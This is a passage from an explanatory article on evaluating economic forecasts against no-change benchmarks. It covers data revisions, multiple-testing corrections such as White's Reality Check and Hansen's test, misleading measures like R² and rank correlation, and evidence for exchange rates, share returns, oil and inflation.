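| Nominal bilateral | 0.76 | 80% of countries | 4% of countries |
| Real bilateral | 0.87 | 81% | 31% |
| Nominal effective | 0.96 | 54% | 37% |
| Real effective | 0.97 | 65% | 56% |

For nominal bilateral rates, the models' success came almost entirely from the choice of benchmark. They beat the end-of-month price in only 4 per cent of countries, about what chance would produce. The end-of-month price also correctly predicted whether the monthly average would rise or fall 71 per cent of the time, close to the 74 per cent found for a simulated random walk, so high directional accuracy does not prove skill here. The results for effective rates are more favourable to the models, because the two benchmarks are almost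 equally accurate and the models beat both in many countries.

Benmoussa and colleagues found a similar effect for oil. Using the month's last price instead of its average reduced the squared error of the one-month no-change forecast by 40 per cent, while published gains from combining several models were often 12 per cent or less.

### Data that nobody had at the time

Statistical agencies revise many figures after publishing them. If the first estimate of growth for a quarter is 1 per cent and a later revision makes it 2 per cent, a model given the 2 per cent figure has information that no forecaster had at the time. The no-change forecast gains from the revision too, but a model with ten revised inputs may gain more. A fair test uses real-time data, meaning the figures as they stood on each forecast date. Diebold observes that model comparisons rarely use such data. Using real-time data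 matters a great deal for most macroeconomic series, but little for share prices or exchange rates, which nobody revises.

Publication delays cause trouble even when the data are never revised. At the end of March 2023, the latest US consumer price index was February's, and some poorer countries publish theirs two or three months late. *Forecasts of Period-average Exchange Rates* therefore gives its models only the price data that forecasters would have had at the time. It fills in the missing months by assuming that inflation stays at its latest known rate, which is itself a no-change forecast.

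Data revisions also affect the test statistics. *Tests of Equal Predictive Ability with Real-Time Data* (Clark and McCracken, 2007) adapts the accuracy tests to allow for revisions. In simulations, the adapted tests had reasonable error rates in most circumstances.

### Trying many models

When a model is exactly as accurate as a no-change forecast, a 5 per cent test will show a false win one time in twenty. If a researcher tests twenty unrelated models like this, the chance that at least one appears to win is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64 per cent, and readers usually see only the winner. Diebold warns that out-of-sample testing also lets researchers try several starting dates for the test period and report the most favourable one.

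The cleanest remedy is to choose one model using the earlier data and test it once on the later data, but the result still needs a formal significance test. When Gogas's software chose a model this way for random-walk targets, the model still had a lower RMSE than the no-change forecast in 21 to 25 per cent of data sets. Also requiring a significant Diebold-Mariano result removed nearly all of these false wins.

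If the researcher has already tried many models on the same test data, the threshold for declaring a winner has to account for all of them. Halbert White's Reality Check (2000) does this by resampling. The researcher finds the largest average reduction in loss any model achieves over the benchmark, then redraws the test dates many times in blocks, which keeps neighbouring periods together. In each redraw, the researcher shifts every model's loss differences so that none truly beats the benchmark, and records the largest average reduction that arises by luck. The p-value is the share of redraws in which this figure is at least as large as the original one. Very poor models can make the test too cautious, so Peter Hansen's test of superior predictive ability (2005) divides each model's average loss difference by its standard error and limits the influence of the poor ones. In Gogas's simulations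 with a strong signal, Hansen's test detected it in 43 per cent of data sets and White's in none.

Such a test can prevent a premature claim of success, as in forecasts of American unemployment. Gogas compared ten models on forecasts made from 2010 onwards. Twelve months ahead, the best of them, a method that adds up many small decision trees, had an RMSE 19 per cent lower than the no-change forecast. But the earlier data had favoured a different model, whose RMSE turned out 16 per cent higher, and Hansen's test gave a p-value of 0.12 after allowing for the search across models. The tree method may have a real advantage, but new data would be needed to confirm it.

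### Measures that reward noise

Forecasts that contain no information can score well on some measures of accuracy. R², the share of variance that a forecast explains, compares the forecast with the mean of the test period, which is a very poor forecast of a random walk. In Gogas's simulations, the chosen model had an R² above 0.5 in more than 90 per cent of random-walk data sets, with a median of 0.84.

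A model can have a positive rank correlation and still have larger errors than a no-change forecast. Rank correlation, which analysts of financial forecasts often use, is 1 when the forecasts put the outcomes in exactly the right order and 0 when the order is random. In a study of share-index futures, Upadhyay fixed the models and success criteria in advance and opened the main test data only once. Upadhyay calculated the rank correlation across the forecasts within each day and averaged it over days. A trivial rule, which predicts that the price will return to its average over the last 400 minutes, scored +0.35 for moves 30 minutes ahead and +0.60 for moves two hours ahead. One large neural network scored +0.19 although its average absolute error was 1.72 times that of a no-change forecast.

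Upadhyay proves that a random walk can produce such scores. Let the log price be a random walk whose steps have variance σ², and take n forecasts made in one day. Put the forecasts in a list x and the outcomes in a list y, each a weighted sum of the steps: x = Ae and y = Be, where e is the list of steps and the matrices A and B hold the weights. No forecast uses a step that comes after it. The expected covariance within the day is then

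E[cov(x, y)] = (σ²/n) × tr(AᵀHB), where H = I − 11ᵀ/n

Here tr means the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries, I is the identity matrix, and 1 is a column of ones, so that H subtracts the day's mean. Each forecast taken alone has no connection with its outcome, but the covariance is generally not zero. The day's mean forecast depends on prices from late in the day, and those prices already include the earlier outcomes. In the simplest case the forecast is minus the current log price and the outcome is the next step, which gives

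E[cov(x, y)] = σ² × (n − 1) / (2n)

This is positive whenever there is more than one forecast in the day.

Two forecasts are enough to show why. If the price rises after the first, the rule predicts a lower return at the second than it did at the first. The second return averages zero, which is lower than the rise that followed the first forecast. If the price falls, the same reasoning applies in reverse. The forecasts therefore tend to rank the two returns correctly, yet neither helps anyone to trade. The same effect makes least squares underestimate φ in short samples.

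The proposition concerns ordinary covariance, so Upadhyay used simulation for the rank correlation. On a pure random walk, the return-to-average rule scored +0.30 and +0.52 at the two horizons. Upadhyay also gave each real one-minute return a random sign, which removes any predictable direction but keeps the pattern of calm and busy periods. On these data the rule scored +0.33 and +0.58, about 95 per cent of its score on the real data. A rule that follows recent trends scored below zero on the same random walks, so uninformative forecasts can receive negative scores as well as positive ones. When Upadhyay ranked the forecasts from all days together, the return-to-average rule's correlation fell to about −0.03 and −0.04. Upadhyay recommends either pooling forecasts in this way or ranking different assets at the same moment, and reporting the score on sign-randomised data alongside.

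## Does anything beat it for exchange rates, share prices and oil?

The best-known case of a no-change forecast beating economic models concerns exchange rates. By the end of the 1970s, several models fitted the behaviour of the major currencies well. Richard Meese and Kenneth Rogoff, then at the Federal Reserve Board, tested these models on data not used to fit them.

### The Meese-Rogoff test

Meese and Rogoff (1983), in *Empirical Exchange Rate Models of the Seventies*, tested three structural models, all special cases of one equation:

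s = a0 + a1(m − m\*) + a2(y − y\*) + a3(r − r\*) + a4(π − π\*) + a5TB + a6TB\* + u

Here, s is the logarithm of the dollar price of a foreign currency, m and y are the logarithms of the money supply and real income, r is the short-term interest rate, π is expected long-run inflation and TB is the accumulated trade balance. An asterisk marks the foreign country's values, and u is whatever the equation leaves out.

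The Frenkel-Bilson model omits the inflation and trade terms and assumes that purchasing power parity always holds, meaning a sum of money buys the same goods in either country once converted. The Dornbusch-Frankel model lets prices adjust slowly and adds the inflation term. The Hooper-Morton model uses the whole equation.

Meese and Rogoff used monthly data from March 1973, when the major currencies began to float, to June 1981. They forecast the dollar's rate against the German mark, the yen and the pound, and its trade-weighted average against ten currencies. Starting in November 1976, they refitted each model every month and forecast one, three, six and twelve months ahead. That gave about 55 one-month forecasts for each rate.

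Meese and Rogoff gave the structural models the true future values of their explanatory variables instead of forecasts of them. A forecast made in January 1978 for January 1979, for example, used the actual money supplies, incomes and interest rates of January 1979. If the models still failed, their defenders could not blame errors in forecasting these inputs.

In the main comparison, no model had a lower RMSE than the no-change forecast at any horizon. A vector autoregression and an autoregression on the exchange rate's own past did no better. The forward rate, the price traders agree today for a later exchange, beat the no-change forecast only for the mark at twelve months.

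Meese and Rogoff suspected that the money terms were a problem, because the usual relation between money and income had broken down in the United States. They therefore also ran a version with price levels in place of money supplies. The table gives that version's RMSEs, which are roughly percentages of the exchange rate.

| Dollar against | Months ahead | No change | Frenkel-Bilson | Dornbusch-Frankel | Hooper-Morton |
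|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mark | 1 | 3.17 | 3.31 | 3.78 | 3.68 |
| Mark | 12 | 12.98 | 15.25 | 16.89 | 17.52 |
| Yen | 1 | 3.70 | 3.70 | 4.42 | 4.18 |
| Yen | 12 | 18.31 | 21.80 | 20.55 | 20.65 |
| Pound | 1 | 2.56 | 2.57 | 2.78 | 2.94 |
| Pound | 12 | 9.96 | 12.51 | 12.28 | 14.77 |
| Ten currencies | 1 | 1.99 | 2.18 | 2.29 | 2.48 |
| Ten currencies | 12 | 8.65 | 10.48 | 9.52 | 9.45 |

At twelve months the models' errors were 9 to 48 per cent larger than those of the no-change forecast, which was also poor, with a typical error of 18 per cent for the yen a year ahead. Other versions of the models were sometimes more accurate than no change, but none was consistently so across currencies. For the yen against the mark, for example, the Dornbusch-Frankel model had a twelve-month RMSE of 16.0, compared with 19.4 for the no-change forecast.

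Moosa and Burns (2015), in *Demystifying the Meese–Rogoff Puzzle*, object that Meese and Rogoff did not test whether the differences in forecast error were statistically significant. With 55 forecasts, such a test would have had little power. But Meese and Rogoff claimed only that the models were not significantly better than the no-change forecast, and a model with a larger error cannot be significantly better. Rogoff later stressed that they had proved only that the no-change forecast was no worse, not that it was more accurate.

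Moosa and Burns also call the result natural, because exchange rates change little from month to month and so the no-change forecast has a small error. That explains little here, because the models were given the future values of the variables that were supposed to move currencies. With those values, a correct equation would have accounted for much of the change, however small.

Meese and Rogoff also tested whether the models had failed because a few years of monthly data were too little to estimate their coefficients well. In a companion study, *The Out-of-Sample Failure of Empirical Exchange Rate Models* (1983), they took the coefficients from economic theory and earlier research instead. They tried 1,140 combinations across the three models, and none beat the no-change forecast for any of the three currencies at horizons under twelve months.

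At 36 months, the best combinations of coefficients had errors 30 to 50 per cent smaller than the no-change forecast. But Meese and Rogoff picked those combinations after seeing the results, the best coefficients changed from one horizon to the next, and the data covered fewer than three separate 36-month periods. When they replaced the actual future values of the Dornbusch-Frankel model's inputs with predicted ones, over 90 per cent of the combinations did worse than the no-change forecast at every horizon for the pound and the yen.

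### Why a market price should be hard to forecast

Suppose traders learn on Monday that the pound will be worth 5 per cent more on Friday. They buy immediately to profit from the rise, and their buying pushes the price up until there is nothing left to gain, so the rise happens on Monday. Any further change by Friday depends on news that nobody had on Monday. Economists call a market efficient when its prices already reflect the available information. The latest price in such a market is a hard forecast to beat because other people have already acted on whatever a forecaster knows.

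The argument rules out easy profits, but not every predictable change. Shareholders want a reward for bearing risk, so share prices should rise on average. Holders of pounds earn the British interest rate, so if American rates are 3 points higher, nobody will hold pounds unless they expect the pound to gain about 3 per cent a year, or 0.25 per cent a month. This condition is known as uncovered interest parity. If the typical monthly forecast error is 3 per cent, perfect knowledge of this drift would cut the RMSE by about a third of one per cent. Even that gain is doubtful in practice, because the forward rate, which has the interest gap built into it, did no better than the spot rate in most of Meese and Rogoff's comparisons.

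Market efficiency explains why forecasters fail, but not the Meese-Rogoff result, because the models in that test used information that no trader could have had.

### Engel and West's theorem

In 2005 the economists Charles Engel and Kenneth West showed that an exchange rate can depend entirely on economic fundamentals, such as money and income, and still behave almost like a random walk. In a simplified form that leaves out the risk premium, their starting point is

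s(t) = (1 − b) × f(t) + b × E[s(t+1)]

where f(t) is a combination of the fundamentals, E[s(t+1)] is the exchange rate that traders now expect for the next period, and b is the discount factor, a number between 0 and 1. Next period's rate depends in the same way on the one after, and substituting again and again gives the present-value formula:

s(t) = (1 − b) × {f(t) + b × E[f(t+1)] + b² × E[f(t+2)] + …}

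The exchange rate is thus a weighted average of current and expected future fundamentals. When b is near 1, most of the weight is on fundamentals far in the future. With monthly periods and b = 0.97, 69 per cent of the weight is on fundamentals a year or more away.

The theorem states that if shocks to the fundamentals have permanent effects, changes in the exchange rate become unpredictable as b approaches 1. A simple case shows how. Let the change in the fundamentals be partly predictable, with a share ρ of each change carrying over to the next:

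Δf(t+1) = ρ × Δf(t) + e(t+1)

where e is an unpredictable shock. Putting this into the present-value formula gives

Δs(t+1) = [ρ × (1 − b) × Δf(t) + e(t+1)] / (1 − bρ)

The predictable part is multiplied by 1 − b, so it shrinks to zero as b approaches 1. With ρ = 0.5, a forecaster who knows the whole process has an RMSE 13 per cent lower than that of the no-change forecast if b = 0, 4 per cent lower if b = 0.5 and 0.2 per cent lower if b = 0.9. Traders who look far ahead have already priced in the foreseeable growth of the fundamentals, so only the shock is left.

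So a model's failure to forecast better than no change does not prove that the model is wrong. In the example, the fundamentals completely determine the exchange rate. The theorem does not apply if the fundamentals instead return to a mean and follow a first-order autoregression. The exchange rate then has the same φ as the fundamentals, whatever the value of b, and is predictable to the same limited degree.

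The theorem also does not explain the Meese-Rogoff result. Anyone given the true Δf(t+1) in the example could calculate the exchange rate exactly, because f(t+1) reveals the shock. Rogoff (2008) makes this objection to Engel, West and their co-author Nelson Mark in *Comment on "Exchange Rate Models Are Not As Bad As You Think"*. Models that fit badly even with the realised fundamentals must have some other problem, such as shifting coefficients or missing variables. The missing variable could be the risk premium, the extra return that traders demand for holding one currency rather than another. Rogoff notes that when b is near 1, even small shocks to this premium can have large and lasting effects on the exchange rate.

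The theorem has a testable implication: exchange rates should help to predict the fundamentals, because they reflect traders' expectations. Rogoff calls this a constructive result but wonders why, if the link is strong, it does not show up more clearly in out-of-sample tests. Kano's *Exchange Rates and Fundamentals: Closing a Two-Country Model* raises a different doubt, which is that in a standard two-country model, a discount factor of 1 implies joint movements of exchange rates and fundamentals that are inconsistent with the data.

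### Forty years of further attempts

Economists expected exchange-rate models to improve as data accumulated and financial markets developed. A quarter of a century later, Rogoff was surprised at how well the original finding, that the models did not beat a no-change forecast, had held up at horizons of one month to one year. One exception is that the Australian, New Zealand and Canadian dollars move with the world prices of those countries' commodity exports, but a forecaster can use this only by predicting those prices. Another is that currencies react in the expected direction within moments of a central bank's interest-rate announcement, but other influences outweigh the effect within a month.

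Rossi (2013) concludes in *Exchange Rate Predictability* that whether exchange rates can be forecast depends on the predictor, horizon, period, model and method of evaluation. The most successful models were linear, had few coefficients, and used either a country's net foreign assets or a Taylor rule, which describes how a central bank sets interest rates in response to inflation and the state of the economy. The hardest benchmark to beat was the no-change forecast without drift.

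Researchers disagree about the Taylor-rule models. Ince, Molodtsova and Papell list seven studies, published between 2008 and 2015, in which these models beat a random walk. Jackson and Magkonis (2024), in *Exchange rate predictability*, collected 8,413 relative RMSEs from the literature and found no sign that Taylor-rule models were more accurate than the older monetary ones. The choice of test may explain part of the disagreement. Rogoff points out that some models in Engel, Mark and West's results pass the Clark-West test despite having larger errors than the no-change forecast.

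The average ratio in Jackson and Magkonis's collection is 1.042, so the typical published model had an RMSE about 4 per cent larger than the no-change forecast. Some features went with better results:

| Feature of the forecast | Effect on relative RMSE |
|---|---|
| Based on purchasing power parity, compared with a monetary model | about 7% lower |
| Estimated on many countries together | about 3% lower |
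| Each extra year of horizon | roughly 2% lower |
| Nonlinear, compared with linear | about 5% higher |
| Vector autoregression or model of the whole economy, compared with linear | about 6% higher |

The 8,413 figures are far from independent, since many come from the same few currencies over the same decades. Some of the studies also used monthly averages, which make a model look more accurate than it is. With those cautions, the pattern is consistent with Rossi's preference for small linear models.

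Instability may explain why so many wins over the no-change forecast do not last. *A Review of Research on the Unstable Relation Between Exchange Rates* (2026) concludes that the relation between currencies and their fundamentals probably changes often, and that the best predictors change with it. Since 1987 researchers have responded with coefficients that vary over time, weighted combinations of forecasts and, more recently, machine learning.

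### Betting on purchasing power parity

Michele Ca' Zorzi and Michał Rubaszek (2020), in *Exchange rate forecasting on a napkin*, beat the no-change forecast with almost no modelling. The real exchange rate is the nominal rate adjusted for the two countries' price levels, and under purchasing power parity it should return to a stable average. They found that it does, mostly through changes in the nominal rate. Their forecast assumes that relative prices stay the same and that the nominal rate moves the real rate back to its average at a fixed pace, which they set in advance instead of estimating. With monthly data for 1975–2017 on the major floating currencies, this rule beat both the no-change forecast and versions with an estimated pace.

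Take a currency 20 per cent above its average real value. With a half-life of three years, meaning that half of any gap closes in that time, the rule predicts a fall of about 4 per cent of its value in the first year and 9 per cent by the end of the third. Rogoff puts the half-life at two to four years. If the real rate follows a first-order autoregression and relative prices do not move, the formula for the true model's relative RMSE gives the most that such a rule could gain on the no-change forecast:

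| Half-life of the gap | 1 month ahead | 1 year | 3 years | 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 0.7% | 7.6% | 17.7% | 23.3% |
| 3 years | 0.5% | 5.3% | 13.4% | 18.9% |
| 4 years | 0.4% | 4.1% | 10.7% | 15.7% |

These ceilings assume that the forecaster knows the average real rate and the half-life exactly. They fit the published record fairly well. Over a few months the possible gain is too small to detect in any existing data set, but after a few years it is large enough to matter.

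### Are the long-horizon wins real?

Long-horizon gains are larger, but they are also harder to verify. Twenty years of data contain 240 months and only four separate five-year periods. Engel and Wu (2023), in *Forecasting the U.S. Dollar in the 21st Century*, show how badly this can mislead. They regressed the change in the dollar's value over the next h months on nothing but its current level:

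s(t+h) − s(t) = α + β × s(t) + u(t+h)

In data from January 1999 to March 2020, the level accounted for 76 per cent of the variance of the five-year change in the average of nine currencies. It fitted the changes over one, three and five years better than any of a dozen financial indicators that other researchers proposed, such as the VIX index of expected share-price volatility.

Engel and Wu then ran the same regressions on artificial histories in which the exchange rate was a pure random walk. The regressions appeared to predict these rates too, often enough that Engel and Wu could not reject a random walk for the real data at the usual thresholds. As with Upadhyay's return-to-average rule, the highs in any fixed window tend to come before falls and the lows before rises, which the regression measures as predictability. The Clark-West test for out-of-sample forecasts also gave significant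 results too often at these horizons.

Failing to reject a random walk does not prove that exchange rates follow one. Engel and Wu add that in many cases the evidence came close to the threshold for rejection, and that a longer sample might settle the matter. They do establish, as a minimum standard, that an economic variable should forecast the exchange rate better than the rate's own level does before anyone credits the variable with predictive power.

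An earlier study by Lutz Kilian and Mark Taylor, *Why Is It So Difficult to Beat the Random Walk Forecast*, suggests how exchange rates could be predictable without tests detecting it. In their model, traders disagree about the right exchange rate when it is near its fundamental value and agree when it is far away, so the rate is pulled back strongly only after large departures. These are rare, and a few decades of data contain too few of them to show that a model can beat the no-change forecast out-of-sample.

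The boldest recent claim comes from Darvas and Schepp (2024), in *Exchange rates and fundamentals*. They begin from Engel and West's equation but stop the substitution after a finite number of periods, which leaves an expected future exchange rate that nobody can observe. In its place they put a synthetic forward rate:

d(n) = s + interest-rate gap over the next n periods

They show that when n is long, d(n) is roughly proportional to the gap between the currency's fundamental value and its actual value, so it can forecast the next month's change. Longer forecasts repeat the one-month step. The inputs are available the same day and nobody revises them.

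Darvas and Schepp report that this model beat the no-change forecast for the three exchange rates among the dollar, the pound and the mark (later the euro) between January 1990 and January 2023. It did so at every horizon from one month to five years, on four measures of accuracy. The one exception was the dollar-mark rate in the few years around the collapse of Lehman Brothers in 2008.

Success at one month would overturn the Meese-Rogoff result, so it needs confirmation from others. There are two reasons for caution. First, the forward rate contains the current exchange rate, so the model partly predicts that high currencies will fall, and Engel and Wu found that the accuracy of such predictions is easy to overrate. Darvas and Schepp ran simulations to guard against this. Second, they published results only for the three currency pairs for which statistical tests most clearly showed a return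 to a mean. They say that nine other pairs also gave excellent results, but leave those for later research.

*Reconciling Random Walks and Predictability* (2025), by the International Monetary Fund economist Bakker, looks for predictability only in the medium term. It treats an exchange rate as the sum of a slow random walk and a cycle that returns to normal. The cycle has time to unwind over a few years, but the random walk dominates over much longer periods, so predictability should rise with the horizon and then fall. To measure the cycle, Bakker used surveys of what investors in nine advanced economies expected over the next year. The two-year forecast is the expected one-year change multiplied by 1.5, and the multiplier rises to 2.5 for the five-year forecast.

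For the yen at five years, the average squared error was 0.51 times that of the no-change forecast, which makes the RMSE 29 per cent smaller. The gains for the euro and the Danish krone were similar, but these count as one case because Denmark pegs the krone to the euro. A 29 per cent gain is suspiciously large, because it equals the most that a first-order autoregression allows, and one with a three-year half-life would allow only 19 per cent. Surveys may add information that past exchange rates lack. But the data cover only 2000 to 2024, fewer than five separate five-year periods, and Bakker assumed the multiples after seeing regressions on the same data.

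For the major currencies, no method reliably beats the no-change forecast up to about a year ahead. From about three years ahead, a forecast of slow return to purchasing power parity probably beats it, by roughly 10 to 20 per cent in RMSE if the half-life estimates are right.

### Share returns

Share price forecasts are usually compared with the historical average return, because shares tend to rise and a model could comfortably beat the no-change forecast at long horizons just by predicting that. In Nau's figures for the S&P 500 index, predicting an unchanged price gives an RMSE about 1 per cent larger than predicting average growth when forecasting one month ahead, and about 10 per cent larger a year ahead.

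In *A Comprehensive Look at the Empirical Performance of Equity Premium Prediction* (2008), Ivo Welch and Amit Goyal tested variables that earlier researchers had proposed for predicting the equity premium, the return on shares above that on safe government bills. These included dividend yields, interest rates and inflation. Most of the models had predicted poorly for thirty years, and much of their apparent success came from the oil shock of 1973–75. An investor using them would have done no better than one who assumed the average premium to date.

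Goyal, Welch and Athanasse Zafirov repeated the exercise with data to the end of 2021, adding 29 variables from 26 papers that had appeared since. More than a third of the new variables were no longer statistically significant even in the data used to fit them. Half of the rest did badly out of sample. A handful still performed reasonably well.

Researchers in this field report an out-of-sample R²:

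R² = 1 − (model's sum of squared errors / historical average's sum of squared errors)

John Campbell and Samuel Thompson (2008) argue that even a monthly R² of about 0.5 per cent can be valuable to investors. A model with that R² would have an RMSE only 0.25 per cent below that of the historical average. By the same arithmetic as for the autoregression with φ = 0.95, a Diebold-Mariano test would need about 5,000 monthly forecasts, or more than 400 years of data, to have an 80 per cent chance of confirming the gain. The record therefore cannot rule out some predictability in share returns, but it does show that any predictability is slight or short-lived.

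### Oil

A foreseeable change in the price of oil can persist in a way that it could not for a currency, because traders are limited in how far they can act on it. If they expect the price to rise, they can buy oil now and store it, but storage is costly and tanks are limited. If they expect it to fall, they can sell their stocks, but only until those run out.

Futures prices, which are agreed now for later delivery, are of little help. Ron Alquist and Lutz Kilian (2010), in *What do we learn from the price of crude oil futures?*, found that futures prices tended to forecast the spot price less accurately than a no-change forecast did.

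Models of the oil market have done better. In *Real-time forecasts of the real price of oil* (2012), Christiane Baumeister and Lutz Kilian fitted vector autoregressions to global oil-market variables, using the data available at the time, from 1991 to 2010. These models could beat the no-change forecast up to a year ahead. In the best cases they cut the average squared error by 25 per cent at one month and 24 per cent at three, which is about 13 per cent in RMSE at both horizons.

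But the models were forecasting a monthly average price, and the no-change benchmark was also a monthly average. Benmoussa and colleagues found that repeating the month's last price cuts the one-month squared error by 40 per cent, more than the best of these models did. At three months, the last price should cut the squared error by only about 12 per cent if daily prices follow a random walk. A model with a 24 per cent reduction would then still have an RMSE about 7 per cent lower than the last-price forecast.

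## Does anything beat it for inflation?

Nobody can store haircuts or rental housing the way traders store oil, so a foreseeable rise in consumer prices need not happen at once. Many firms also change their prices only occasionally. Economists therefore had reason to expect to forecast inflation better than exchange rates.

Their main tool was the Phillips curve. In 1958 the New Zealand economist A. W. Phillips showed that British wages had risen faster in years of low unemployment, when employers had to compete for workers. Higher wages in turn push up prices. The simple relation broke down in the 1970s, when inflation and unemployment were both high, and economists revised it to allow for people's expectations of inflation. In the revised version, low unemployment makes inflation rise instead of merely making it high:

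inflation over the next year − inflation over the past year = −β × (u − u\*)

Here u is the unemployment rate, u\* is the unemployment rate at which inflation stays constant (the NAIRU), and β measures how strongly inflation responds to the gap between them. If β is zero, the equation becomes a no-change forecast of the inflation rate.

### Atkeson and Ohanian's test

Atkeson and Ohanian (2001), in *Are Phillips Curves Useful for Forecasting Inflation?*, tested whether using unemployment improved on that forecast for the United States. They compared the no-change forecast with forecasts from the textbook equation above, two richer models, and the staff of the Federal Reserve Board. The richer models added past values of inflation and used either unemployment or an index of 85 indicators of economic activity.

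The test covered the fifteen years from 1984 to 1999. According to *The Magic's Gone* (Clement, 2001), the no-change forecast was 88 per cent more accurate than the textbook model, at least 4 per cent more accurate than the model with the activity index, and about as accurate as the richer unemployment model. The comparison with the Fed's staff forecasts stopped in 1996 because the Fed publishes them only after several years. The staff's errors were about 1 per cent larger than those of the no-change forecast.

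Atkeson and Ohanian tried 264 versions of the two richer models, with three price indexes and different numbers of past values. The RMSE ranged from 0.99 to 1.94 times that of the no-change forecast, so the best version reduced the error by 1 per cent and the worst almost doubled it. The models were also no better than a coin flip at predicting whether inflation would rise or fall.

Inflation had become less responsive to unemployment. In data for 1960–83, an unemployment rate of 4 per cent implied that inflation would rise by about 1 percentage point over the next year, compared with only a quarter of a point in data for 1984–99. Atkeson and Ohanian concluded that economists should stop looking for a Phillips curve that forecasts inflation.

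### How much depends on the period

Stock and Watson (2008), in *Phillips Curve Inflation Forecasts*, reviewed fifteen years of research and found that Atkeson and Ohanian's result largely held for the years the pair had studied, but not for all others. In one of the replies they describe, Jonas Fisher, Chin Te Liu and Ruilin Zhou found that Phillips curves beat the no-change forecast in 1977–84 and, for one price index, in 1993–2000. Models with the activity index also correctly predicted whether inflation would rise or fall 60 to 70 per cent of the time.

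Phillips curves had their greatest success in the early 1980s, when unemployment rose sharply and inflation then fell. Stock and Watson tested 192 forecasting procedures on American data from 1953 to 2008 and call the curves' performance episodic. They found that Phillips curves did better than other models with several variables, but had no lasting advantage over a good model that used only past inflation.

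The clearest figures come from Stock and Watson's earlier paper, *Why Has U.S. Inflation Become Harder to Forecast?* (2007), which forecasts the price index for GDP. It reports each method's average squared error relative to that of the same autoregression. These ratios imply that in 1970–83 the unemployment model's root mean squared error (RMSE) four quarters ahead was 0.91 times that of a forecast that repeats the past year's inflation. In 1984–2004 it was 1.29 times as large.

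Inflation also became steadier and easier to forecast over the same years. The typical error of the no-change forecast four quarters ahead fell from about 1.9 percentage points to 0.6. Because models lost their advantage during this period, a forecaster could be more accurate than before and still do no better than repeating last year's figure.

These ratios are weaker evidence that the Phillips curve broke down than they appear. One-year forecasts made each quarter from 1990 to 2003 cover only 14 separate years of outcomes. In a 2006 study that Stock and Watson discuss, Todd Clark and Michael McCracken found that chance could explain much of the models' poor performance even if the Phillips curve had been stable.

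### A slow trend plus passing noise

Stock and Watson explain the changing results with a model that contains no unemployment at all. It splits each quarter's inflation, π(t), into a trend and noise:

π(t) = τ(t) + η(t)

τ(t) = τ(t−1) + ε(t)

The trend τ is a random walk, so the shocks ε last, while the noise η affects one quarter only. The best forecast at every horizon is today's trend. Nobody observes the trend directly, but a forecaster can update an estimate of it each quarter:

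new estimate = θ × old estimate + (1 − θ) × latest inflation

The number θ lies between 0 and 1 and depends on how large the trend shocks are compared with the noise:

θ + 1/θ = 2 + (variance of ε / variance of η)

The estimate follows the latest figure closely when trend shocks are large and θ is small, but averages over many quarters when noise dominates and θ is large.

For 1960–83, Stock and Watson estimate that the trend shocks had a standard deviation of 0.91 points and the noise 0.66, which gives θ = 0.28. The forecast puts 73 per cent of the weight on the latest quarter and 20 per cent on the one before it. For 1984–2004, the trend shocks shrank to 0.26 points and the noise was almost unchanged at 0.61, so θ = 0.66. The last four quarters get weights of 34, 23, 15 and 10 per cent, fairly close to the equal weights in Atkeson and Ohanian's past-year average.

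Their benchmark therefore suited the period in which they tested it. In the model, a forecast that instead repeats the latest quarter's inflation has a one-quarter-ahead RMSE √(1 + θ²) times that of the best forecast. The RMSE is 4 per cent larger for 1960–83 and 20 per cent larger for 1984–2004.

Stock and Watson also re-estimated θ each quarter from the previous ten years of data. The table compares that version and the unemployment model with the past-year average, using relative RMSEs calculated from their published results.

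| Quarters ahead | Unemployment model, 1970–83 | Unemployment model, 1984–2004 | Trend and noise, 1970–83 | Trend and noise, 1984–2004 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.66 | 0.88 | 0.65 | 0.90 |
| 4 | 0.91 | 1.29 | 0.90 | 1.02 |
| 8 | 0.78 | 1.46 | 0.94 | 1.02 |

One quarter ahead, both models beat the past-year average in both periods, but including unemployment made little difference. At two years, the unemployment model was clearly more accurate than the average in the first period and much less accurate in the second. The trend model was never more than 2 per cent worse than the average. In a fuller version, Stock and Watson let the sizes of both kinds of shock drift over time, so that the forecast adapts when inflation becomes more or less persistent.

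Later attempts to improve the Phillips curve have improved forecasts only slightly. Bargman, Medda and Sharma (2026), in *Latent Variable Phillips Curve*, combined several indicators into a single measure of price pressure and tested 3,968 combinations on US data from 1983 to 2025. Their models usually beat traditional Phillips curves six to eight quarters ahead, but their gains over models based on past inflation were small.

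### Surveys and judgement

*Forecasting Inflation* (Faust and Wright, 2013) compared many methods and found that judgemental forecasts from surveys beat model forecasts, often by a wide margin. But Bargman and colleagues note that the surveys' RMSE was less than 20 per cent below the naive forecast's at horizons from the current quarter to four quarters ahead.

A gain of that size fits the trend-and-noise model. For 1984–2004 the model's average squared error four quarters ahead was 0.35. Uncertainty about the current trend accounted for 0.13, later trend shocks for another 0.13 and later noise for the rest. A forecaster who knew the current trend exactly would have had an RMSE about 21 per cent lower than the model's. Survey respondents may come close to knowing it, because they can consider a central bank's announced target or notice that a jump in prices came from a one-off tax change.

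Faust and Wright also found that a simple rule was about as accurate as the surveys. The rule starts from the survey's estimate of inflation in the current quarter and moves smoothly towards the survey's long-run forecast. If the current estimate is 4 per cent and the long-run forecast is 2 per cent, the path might be 3.5, 3, 2.5 and 2. Most of the surveys' accuracy therefore seems to come from good estimates of where inflation is now and where it will settle.

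Knowledge of the present may be the more important part. *Predicting Inflation* (Gneiting and Thorarinsdottir, 2010) compared the Survey of Professional Forecasters, a long-running American survey, with no-change forecasts that gave a probability for each possible outcome. The professionals did better for the current quarter, for which they already had some monthly prices. For later quarters, the no-change forecasts were equally good. Both studies find that the professionals' advantage is limited to the near term, though they differ on how far ahead it extends.

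Fed staff do not seem to have forecast inflation better than private economists. The Dallas Fed compared 318 staff forecasts of inflation over the next four quarters, made between 1980 and 2019, with the Blue Chip survey of private economists. The average squared error was 1.63 for the staff and 1.58 for the survey.

### The thermostat argument

Unemployment can stop predicting inflation even though it still affects inflation. Similarly, a thermostat can hide a furnace's effect on room temperature. On cold days the furnace burns more gas and the room stays at 20 degrees, so gas use is unrelated to room temperature, although the gas heats the room.

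A central bank can act as the thermostat. Suppose inflation follows

π(t+1) = 2 + z(t) − 0.5 × gap(t) + e(t+1)

where z(t) is price pressure that everyone can foresee, gap(t) is unemployment minus its normal rate, and e(t+1) is a surprise. Each extra point of unemployment lowers inflation by half a point. The central bank wants inflation of 2 per cent and can steer unemployment with interest rates. To cancel the foreseeable pressure it sets gap(t) = 2 × z(t), which leaves

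π(t+1) = 2 + e(t+1)

The table follows five years of this policy, in percentage points.

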